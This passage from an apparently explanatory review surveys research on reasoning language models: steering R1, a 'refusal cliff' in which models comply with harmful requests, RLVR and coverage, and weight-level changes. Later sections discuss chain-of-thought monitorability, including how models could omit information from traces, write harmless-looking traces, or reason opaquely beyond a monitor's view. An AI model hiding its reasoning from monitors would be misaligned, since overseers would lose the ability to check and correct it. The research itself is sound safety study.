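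The hybrid is still impressive, because the base model writes nearly nine tenths of the text without steering and has to get the calculations right. The safest conclusion is that a large base model can carry out most of the steps when a better model guides it at certain points. This is a weaker claim than the paper's title, because the reasoning model may have learned more than timing. The vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's sentences, so they may add some skill as well as bring out what the base model already has.

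Unlike the hybrid's vectors, those of Ward and colleagues did not make a base model backtrack. This may be because Ward and colleagues averaged activations, whereas the hybrid's vectors were optimised to produce the behaviour. Their base model, Llama-3.1-8B, was also the one for which the hybrid recovered least on MATH-500.

### Steering R1 itself

Most steering experiments use small models. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full R1, as described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Steering along the SAEs' features had two unusual properties.

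Goodfire found that steering R1 failed if it began with the first token of the trace. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 processes this opening almost as part of the prompt. As evidence, Goodfire reports tokens with unusually strong activations near the end of the opening, whereas in other models they appear at the very start of the response.

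The second concerned how strongly a feature was amplified. With an ordinary model, amplifying a feature for dogs more strongly produces more text about dogs until the output becomes incoherent. With some of R1's features, the intended effect appeared and then disappeared as the amplification increased, and the model returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. For example, amplifying a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life at some strengths but not at higher ones.

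Goodfire's working hypothesis is that the network detects that its activations have been disturbed and corrects for it, perhaps because training rewarded noticing when a line of reasoning had gone wrong. The effect of random noise in Ward's experiment fits this idea. A more mundane possibility is that later layers respond to a feature only within its normal range. Goodfire had not systematically studied how often the reversal happens, so it's too early to choose between these explanations.

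A strong push that changes nothing is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant. Researchers need to try a range of strengths and report all of them. Model size is no longer much of a reason to skip these tests. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and steering the model while it reasons.

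### A safety failure traced to attention heads

Interventions can also help explain failures. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied why some reasoning models comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe on last-layer activations to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the trace.

In models that often complied with harmful requests, such as R1's distilled 7B and 8B versions, the predicted chance of refusal rose early and stayed high during the reasoning. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no such drop. The researchers call this the refusal cliff, and they conclude that the weaker models recognise harmful requests but something suppresses the refusal.

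The closing tokens are nearly the same in every trace, so any difference between a harmful request and a harmless one has to reach them through attention. The researchers therefore applied the probe separately to what each attention head added to the residual stream at the cliff. A few heads pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating about 3% of the heads, chosen this way, reduced the rate of harmful answers to less than 10%, from 31% to 32% on one set of harmful requests and 19% to 38% on another.

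The ablation is better evidence than the probe. The probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect harmful topics. A high score during the reasoning would then mean only that the model is discussing something harmful, and the drop at the end could reflect a change in what the network represents at that point.

In the ablation experiment, Yin and colleagues measured how often the answers were harmful and treated the rest as refusals, so a damaged model that writes something useless would count as safe. They note that ablating many heads can make the text collapse, so they ablated only a few. They also acknowledge that heads may serve several purposes and that other components can compensate for an ablated head. Ablating the same number of random heads and checking whether the answers are real refusals would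 address most of these problems.

Their measurements also helped them choose training data. Further training on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs lowered the rate of harmful answers on the first set to between 3% and 5%, compared with 1% to 2.5% for the full set of about 40,000. This is useful whether or not the heads are the cause. Examples with a large cliff are ones where the model discusses harm and then complies, and these would probably make good training data under many explanations.

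### Features shared by reasoning and direct answers

Another experiment tried to use ablation to measure trace faithfulness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five ordinary open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They applied the same SAE to the activations at the answer position in both runs and called a feature shared if it was active in both. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured:

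Δp = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, shared features removed)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 after the ablation, Δp is 0.6. The experiment used only questions on which both runs gave the same answer.

The researchers included several controls. One removed the same number of features, chosen at random from those active only in the direct run. Another also chose at random from that group, but kept removing features until the total change to the activation vector was as large as when the shared features were removed. A third removed the features with the largest activations, whether shared or not. The table gives the average Δp across layers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

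| Model | Shared | Random, same number | Random, same size of change | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

The control for size rules out the simplest objection, that removing the shared features merely changes the vector more. But the last column has slightly larger effects than the first in every row, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are strongly active, rather than because they are present in the reasoning run.

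Wang and colleagues also tested whether the shared features were sufficient by keeping only those features. On average, this recovered all of the answer's original probability, compared with 45% for random sets of the same size. However, the results differed greatly between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, random features recovered 92% to 94%, so the shared features had little advantage over random ones.

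Both runs end in the same answer, so the shared features might just represent that answer. To check this, the researchers found the features that are active when the model reads a letter such as "B" by itself and left them out of the ablation. This hardly changed the effect. However, the features active when a model reads a letter may differ from those it uses to write one. On GSM8K, where the answers are numbers instead of letters, the average Δp was only 0.04 to 0.17.

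Calling this faithfulness is also a problem. A high Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning, but the written steps may not have produced the second answer. A model that ignored its trace and answered from the question both times would share many features between the runs and could score very well.

### Following a logic problem through the layers

The most detailed accounts of how a model reasons come from short problems that it solves in one pass. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where the next word should be "True". Changing B to True changes the right answer to "False". They built 20,000 such pairs of prompts, covering 11 rules of logic and one or two steps of inference,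 and tested two Qwen3 models, a Llama model and a Mistral model.

The researchers first replaced the activations of one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. Replacing the facts did the most harm in the early layers, replacing the expression in the middle layers, and replacing the final query in the late layers. They then patched activations at single positions from the original run into the changed run. Most of the effect came from the tokens that end each part, such as the "False" after "B is".

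Part of this pattern follows from how transformers work. The network reads its answer from the last position of the top layer, so the end of the query has to matter in the late layers, and information about the facts has to move to other positions before then. The middle layers are more informative, because there the effect of patching moved from the word that states a fact's value to the token that names the variable. This suggests that the network links each variable to its value before it works out the answer. The researchers also identified attention heads that seem to make this link, along with others that mark where parts end or carry information within a part.

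They repeated the tests with the expression placed before the facts. The three stages came in the same sequence, though closer together, so the order of the prompt alone does not produce them. The pattern was similar in all four models.

But the analysis includes only pairs for which a model got both versions right. Qwen3-8B did so on 75% of pairs and Mistral on 35%. Random guessing would get both right on 25% of pairs, so many of Mistral's successes may be luck. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to successful reasoning and do not settle how the models fail.

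The models also had to answer without writing anything first. In a long trace, a model could write down the value of ¬A and read it back later, which might make some of these stages unnecessary. Researchers would have to repeat the patching on written solutions to find out whether the models still rely on the same heads.

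## Training experiments

To find out where a model's abilities came from, researchers compare the model before and after a stage of training, or repeat the stage with one thing changed. Steering or patching a finished model cannot show this. Many of these training experiments concern a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a base model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

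### Counting attempts

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After RLVR, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second one never. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 0.10 and the RLVR model averages (0.90 + 0)/2 = 0.45. With 64 attempts, the base model averages about 0.999, while the RLVR model reaches only about 0.50. The base model has the higher average from seven attempts onward.

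Pass@1 measures reliability, pass@k at large k measures coverage, and training can raise one while lowering the other. A model that fails on a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, so a measured loss of coverage may only mean that correct solutions have become rare rather than impossible.

### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models, allowing each model k attempts per problem. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Even an RLVR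 model that started nearly 30% ahead eventually lost its lead.

Lucky guessing is probably not the main explanation for this pattern, though it could produce it on AIME. Answers there are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces behind right answers on the hardest problems, those a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

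They then trained 7-billion-parameter models with six reinforcement learning algorithms. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. For all six algorithms, pass@1 after training stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Less varied output explains only part of the lost coverage, because the RLVR model still had lower coverage when the researchers made its sampling as random as the base model's.

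Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that every reasoning path of the RLVR models already exists in the base model's output. Their evidence for this is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | earlier text))

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The RLVR model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of solutions the base model tends to write itself. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions per model for each, which is far too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths.

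The pass@k result is better supported. Yue and colleagues note that DeepSeek had earlier seen a similar trend in one instruction-tuned model on two benchmarks. The result also fits the hybrid-model experiment, in which base models with a little steering came close to models trained by reinforcement learning.

Distillation, by contrast, did extend coverage. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to imitate R1, beat its base model at every k. However, R1 is a much larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a small model can acquire abilities from a stronger one, but not that imitation is the better way to create an ability that no model has yet.

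### Evidence that it can add something

Other researchers disagree. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, known as ProRL, in which models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues by arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

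Several controlled studies suggest an explanation for the conflict. Yuan et al. (2025) and Cheng et al. (2025) used synthetic tasks built from simple operations called atomic skills. In the pens problem, these would be addition and multiplication. Before reinforcement learning, they used SFT to teach some models the atomic skills and others whole worked solutions. According to Hu et al., the models that had learned atomic skills went on to solve kinds of problem outside their training data, while those that had learned whole solutions generalised as poorly as the models in the pessimistic studies.

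After reinforcement learning, more of the remaining mistakes came from getting an individual step wrong, which suggests that the model had become better at combining steps. In a third study, Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which earlier training supplies the basic skills and limits what the model can do, and reinforcement learning improves performance within that limit.

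The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because greater reliability on single steps can produce a new ability on long problems. If a problem takes 60 steps, all of which must be right, and RLVR raises the success rate per step from 80% to 99%, the base model solves the problem in 0.8^60 of its attempts, or about one in 650,000. Even with 256 attempts, it has only a 0.04% chance of solving it. The trained model succeeds 55% of the time. In practice, only the trained model can solve the problem, though someone could still call the change mere "sharpening" because the base model could already do every step.

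On this view, base models overtake RLVR models on school and competition mathematics partly because the problems are short enough to solve by repeated sampling. On longer problems, the RLVR models should do better at any practical number of samples per problem (k). The synthetic studies fit this prediction but do not test it directly on the kind of model that Yue and colleagues used.

### What synthetic tasks can settle

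In synthetic experiments, researchers know everything the model has seen. If the model solves a combination of operations that never appeared in its training, it must have learned to combine them. Researchers can't be as sure about a model pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text, because a solution that seems new may have appeared in a forum post.

Experiments on synthetic tasks can show that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills, and which conditions help, but not how often this happens in frontier training. The skills in a synthetic task are separate by design, but it is hard to say what the atomic skills of a geometry proof are, or whether a base model has them. Large developers also run reinforcement learning for much longer, and on many more kinds of task, than these experiments do.

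The released models that Yue and colleagues tested are more realistic, but none had more than 32 billion parameters. The researchers also left open whether much more RLVR training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They limit their claim to "current RLVR", which in April 2025 meant short runs on fairly small models, so their result does not establish a limit for the systems of late 2026.

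### What imitation and reinforcement each contribute

The studies that Hu and colleagues review mostly agree that SFT widens the range of solutions a model tries and that reinforcement learning narrows it. They also agree that a model fine-tuned on worked solutions often does worse on problems unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning afterwards can recover some of the lost performance, but not if SFT went on so long that the model overfitted its examples.

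The gains from reinforcement learning also seem to carry over better to other subjects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Huan and colleagues, who found that RLVR on mathematics helped in other fields more than SFT did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that the benefits are uneven and that rarer kinds of task need additional training data.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that help models reason: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Base models that already showed these habits improved with reinforcement learning, while models without them gained little from the same training. This helps explain why one group can find large gains from RLVR and another can find almost none.

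Kang and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey by Hu and colleagues, found that reflection, one of these habits, mostly confirms the answer a model already has. Yet training on traces that contain reflection raised the accuracy of the *first* answer a model reached. Text can therefore be useful in training even if the same kind of text does little when the trained model writes it, so what a training example appears to teach may not show how it helps.

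### What changes inside the network

If SFT adds abilities and reinforcement learning mainly selects among them, one might expect SFT to change the network more. Hu and colleagues report evidence for this from Park and colleagues (2025), who looked for circuits in models after different kinds of training. SFT and distillation added many new attention heads to the reasoning circuits, while GRPO, the algorithm that scores each of R1-Zero's outputs against its group, added far fewer. GRPO also seemed to work by trial and error, adding heads, evaluating them and adjusting.

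The finding fits the behavioural results well, but it is subject to the problems of circuit discovery, such as backup heads and rival circuits that fit equally well. The difference in the number of heads is probably more reliable than any list of specific heads, provided researchers used the same method on both kinds of model.

Other researchers compare the weights directly. Any weight matrix W factors into three parts:

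W = U S Vᵀ

When the network multiplies a vector by W, Vᵀ rotates the vector, S stretches it along different axes by amounts called the singular values, and U rotates it again. (These rotations can include reflections.) The columns of U and V are the singular vectors. Jin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly rotates the singular vectors, and that performance on unfamiliar problems depends closely on the orientation of the most important singular vectors. SFT turns these away from their original orientation and reinforcement learning turns them part of the way back, which would explain why reinforcement learning repairs some of the damage from SFT. He and Cao (2025) also found consistent rotations, along with nearly uniform scaling of the singular values across layers.

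Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the update that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights, which is the weights after training minus the weights before. They found that the update's strongest direction accounts for almost all of the gain in reasoning, and that this direction changes almost linearly during training. An update with only one direction has rank 1 and can be written as s·u·vᵀ, where u and v are vectors and s is a number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that takes about 8,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If the path is close to a straight line, a researcher could use the weights at steps 100 and 200 to predict the model at step 400. This would be a rare quantitative prediction about training from a model's internals.

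The two findings may be compatible. Rotating all the singular vectors of a matrix generally changes it in many directions, so the result is not a rank-1 update. But Cai and colleagues' finding is about the part of the change that improves reasoning, and the rest of the rotation may have little effect on performance.

Two further studies suggest that a small change is enough. In a study separate from their work on backtracking, Ward and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter, a small set of extra weights, in every layer of a base model. The adapter induced reasoning, and they used an SAE to find interpretable features in it. Sinii and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for base models and concluded that the gains from reinforcement learning are spread across the whole network. Small changes in each layer can still have a complicated combined effect on a long trace. For example,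 a model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices in each would have 224 separate rank-1 updates.

Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the layers that matter most for mathematics are largely fixed after pretraining. Together with the small updates, this makes it likely that reasoning training adjusts mechanisms already in the base model. These findings are weaker evidence that the training teaches nothing new, since a small adjustment could connect two existing skills for the first time.

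Most of these internal findings still need wider replication. The rotation of singular vectors is the best-supported weight finding because two groups reported it. The rank-1 result needs a control that applies the same analysis to models trained for something unrelated to reasoning, such as a writing style. If their updates also have one dominant direction and follow a straight path, the result describes fine-tuning in general.

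### Training on traces that make no sense

Researchers can also change what a model learns to write. In 2025, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on path-finding problems such as mazes. The reasoning traces were records of how A*, a standard search algorithm, solved each problem. Because the algorithm is known exactly, a program could check every step a model wrote.

Small transformers trained on correct traces solved more problems than those trained on solutions alone, but they often produced an invalid trace before a correct solution. The researchers then trained models on problems paired with unrelated traces. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better, including on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

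So a trace can improve a model's answers without recording how the model found them. The extra tokens might help by giving the network more forward passes before it answers, or by making the solution easier to learn in some other way. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Evidence suggests that the traces of large reasoning models are not as meaningless as those of the maze models. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced a word in the trace of Qwen3-4B, the final answer usually changed as predicted. A model pretrained on ordinary language has already learned what "36 + 59 = 95" means and can use it, whereas the maze models saw only one narrow kind of text. The maze experiment shows that successful training on traces does not prove the traces are meaningful, so researchers have to test a particular model to find out whether it relies on its trace.

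Hu and colleagues cite Palod and colleagues (2025), who found that the length of a trace often reflects how close a problem is to the training data, not how much computation it requires. An easy but unfamiliar problem may therefore get a long trace. This is another reason to be careful with studies that treat length as a measure of difficulty.

### How training affects what a monitor can see

None of this would matter much for safety if training always left traces readable and informative. OpenAI examined whether it does in a study of November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at four influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. They did not use monitorability itself as the outcome. They used two proxies for it:

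- *No-trace capability* is how well a model solves problems when it has to answer without writing any reasoning. A model that can do more in this way has less need to reveal its reasoning to a monitor.
- *Controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about its trace. A model with more control could, in principle, hide more.

Pretraining and architecture affected the first proxy, capability without a trace. It was higher in base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, and some architectural changes also increased it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase the second proxy, controllability. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

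The first result makes sense because a better-trained network can do more in a forward pass, which has a fixed number of steps. In the pens problem, it might write 380 without first writing 95. Architecture can also increase the number of steps. A looped transformer, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more sequential work that never appears as text.

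*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong post by draganover, reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the fine-tuned models can do without a reasoning trace. It also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. The correlation cannot show that perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. This hardly matters for forecasting, since developers will continue to lower perplexity as they build larger, newer models. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how base-model perplexity relates to the length of task its models can complete without a reasoning trace.

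The November finding on reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because it seems to contradict an earlier one. In March, OpenAI reported that controllability fell more than tenfold while OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, went through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Controllability also fell when models reasoned for longer, and rose somewhat with model size. But the November finding is that reinforcement learning can increase control, not that it always does. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics does not encourage a model to keep control over its style, whereas rewarding it for following instructions might. If so, a result from one small model trained on mathematics is a poor guide to models trained on many kinds of task.

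### Why the proxies are imperfect

Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that neither proxy measures monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify "particular aspects of a model's actions". A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write one, and the trace may still reveal what the model is doing. The kinds of misconduct that worry people most, such as a long plan to deceive an overseer, might also be too complicated to work out in a single pass, so no-trace capability on short problems is weak evidence about them.

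A model with a low controllability score may still omit information from its traces, as models did in the hint tests. OpenAI also warned in March that monitorability could decline for other reasons while controllability stays low. If training rewards traces for looking harmless, for example, a model could learn to write harmless-looking traces even if it cannot follow instructions about how to write them.

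*Monitoring Monitorability*, the conference version of an earlier OpenAI study, took a more direct measurement than the two proxies by testing how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behavior from its trace. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero's traces much longer, so it could make traces more informative while also giving models more control over them. The proxies would capture only the second effect.

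Still, the direction that Pachocki and colleagues predict has support beyond their proxies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), they found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Rewarding informative traces

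If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a given prompt is the average over traces and outputs of:

ln P(output | prompt, trace) − ln P(output | prompt)

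Suppose the model answers 380 with probability 0.9 after a particular trace, but only 0.3 on average across all the traces it could have written. The trace contributes ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model would answer 380 after any trace, the contribution is zero. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

Bakker and Anwar tested this training method on three models whose traces had deliberately been made less monitorable by compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose traces had not been degraded this way, the method made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses, and it made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

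These results are promising, but the objective rewards traces that predict the output, even if they don't explain it. A trace that said only "the answer is 380" would score very well without showing the addition or the multiplication. A model could also follow a hint, write a plausible argument for the hinted option, and score well because the argument predicts its choice. Researchers could test whether such training makes traces more faithful by repeating the hint tests and the resampling experiments before and after training.

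## Formal theories and proposed laws

A theory of reasoning models should predict what an untested model or training run will do. Researchers have proposed theories of what transformers can compute, how errors add up over a long solution, and how rewards shift a model's probabilities. Some are theorems whose assumptions may not hold for real models, and others are curves fitted to data.

### What one pass can compute

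Theorists treat a transformer as a machine that reads n symbols and answers yes or no. They ask which problems it could solve for every n with the best possible weights. They keep the number of layers fixed as n grows and usually allow about log n bits of precision for each number.

Under these assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, each computing "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof. A small fixed-depth circuit can replace each layer, using majority gates to compute attention's averages. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has fixed depth.

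Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, and we want to know which cup ends up on the left. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that theorists widely believe this kind of problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. As of August 2026, it was unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two were equal, the theorem would not exclude any problem in P.

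A model that writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement needs only one simple update per pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such writing helps:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as the cups |
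| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved in one step. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the last step at that position and read the symbol written there. The construction needs idealised attention and a slight change to the usual normalisation.

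These theorems do not give the length at which a particular model will fail. A network could combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements would take only ten rounds, which might fit into one pass of a deep model. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal cite experiments in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, as the theory would suggest, but an accumulation of errors would produce the same pattern.

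### Opaque serial depth

The important question for monitoring is how much sequential work a real model can do without writing anything readable. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this. They break the network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations between two readable points, such as two tokens, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

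Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. Multiplying four numbers by their weights takes one round, because the multiplications can happen in parallel, and adding up the results takes two more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation for the Gemma 3 models. For the largest, with T tokens of context:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

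The bound is 11,662 operations at the full context of 131,072 tokens, and doubling the context adds only 20. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden information from each token to the next, the bound instead grows in proportion to the context length, T.

The number does not count reasoning steps, since many of the operations belong to long sums. It also depends on which points count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the measure to a model that writes by repeatedly revising a draft. The model's bound was 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between revisions counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

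*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a rule that developers could apply before training. Roughly, a point in a model's computation counts as readable if pretraining first taught the model to produce natural language there, and it still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning. The rule makes the measure easier to use in an agreement between developers, but a model could still learn to write misleading traces without changing its score.

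### How errors accumulate

Suppose a solution has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the answer. If errors are independent, the model succeeds in 0.99^100, or 37%, of attempts. More generally, if each of n steps goes wrong with probability e and the model catches and corrects a share c of its errors:

success = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

Catching nine errors in ten lowers the effective error rate to 0.1% and raises the success rate to 90%. The same arithmetic fits the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and explains why checking could matter so much on long problems.

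Independence fails when some attempts are bad throughout, for example because the model misread the question. Suppose nine attempts in ten are free of errors, while the tenth has an error rate of 10% per step. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of attempts now succeed without any checking. At 200 steps, the success rate is 13% if errors are independent, but still about 90% if they are clustered in this way. Researchers can therefore test for independence by measuring accuracy at several lengths rather than estimating an error rate from one.

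A check can fail for the same reason as the step it checks. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of its steps. If its checks catch 90% of all errors, it completes 100 steps with no uncorrected error about 90% of the time. If half of the errors are misconceptions, which the checks never catch, and the other half are careless slips, of which they catch 90%, the success rate falls to about 58%.

The assumption that every error matters is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues found that most erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, and von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered from wrong steps researchers had inserted. The formula works best for tasks like the Tower of Hanoi, where the model must output every move and cannot take one back.

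### The laws of reasoning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, proposed two laws for an ideal reasoning model. They define a question's complexity, κ, as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution. The laws are then:

tokens written ≈ α × κ

accuracy = exp(−λ × κ)

The accuracy law restates the independent-error model, and a 99% success rate per step corresponds to a λ of about 0.01. The compute law describes how a model should use its tokens, so a real model that uses them differently does not refute the law.

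In practice, nobody can calculate κ for an ordinary question, so Zhang and colleagues test two consequences of the laws. *Monotonicity* means that a more complex question takes more tokens and is answered correctly less often. *Compositionality* means that when two unrelated questions are posed together, the token counts should add and the accuracies should multiply. If the model solves one question 80% of the time and the other 70%, it should solve both 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, monotonicity and compositionality together imply the laws.

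The test of monotonicity used 40 questions that repeat an operation, such as updating a matrix, each in versions with 1 to 30 repetitions. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the number of tokens used was between 0.875 and 0.995 for the 11 models tested. This is weaker support than it seems. Rank correlation measures only order, so a model whose token use grew with the square of the complexity would also score 1.

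The compositionality test joined 250 pairs of MATH-500 questions, each pair drawn from different subjects. It measured the average gap between the prediction and the result, divided by the average size of the prediction. For tokens, the gap was 32% to 53%, so token counts do not add up as the law requires. In one example, R1 used 1,197 tokens to answer a squaring question but only 817 to answer a longer question that contained it.

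For the logarithm of accuracy, the gap was 49% to 237%, but much of this may be sampling noise, because Zhang and colleagues sampled each question only eight times. If the true accuracy were 90% on each individual question and 81% on each pair, the law would hold perfectly, yet eight samples per question would still produce a gap of nearly 90%. More samples would be needed to tell whether the accuracy law fails.

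They also tried to improve models by training them to follow the compute law. A teacher model wrote eight solutions to each question in a pair and eight to the combined question. From the correct solutions, the researchers chose one for each of the three questions, so that the lengths of the two separate solutions added up as closely as possible to the length of the combined one. They fine-tuned models on these solutions and trained control models on correct solutions chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

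| Model | Before | Random solutions | Additive solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% |

The control rules out imitation of a stronger teacher as the explanation for the whole gain. But the selected solutions may have differed in length from the random ones, and the tests cut models off at 10,240 tokens. That limit may have cut off many solutions, because the 7B model scored 36.3% on AIME 2024 before the extra training, compared with 55.5% in a table in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025). If so, any training that shortened traces would raise accuracy. A control with solutions of matching length would separate this effect from additivity.

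### A law of entropy

Another proposed law concerns reinforcement learning. A model's entropy, H, measures how uncertain it is about each next token. It is zero when the model is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found that accuracy on held-out problems, R, followed entropy closely:

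R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 40% at an entropy of ln 2 and reaches its maximum of 50% at zero entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to which tokens the training rewards. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. Early in training, the model's likely choices tend to be the good ones, so entropy drops.

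The law applies only when nothing in the training deliberately maintains entropy. Cui and colleagues devised two methods for maintaining it, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates to the tokens that would reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the methods in a training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training and raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2. The ceiling of b − a therefore depends on the training recipe and is not a limit on what the model can learn.

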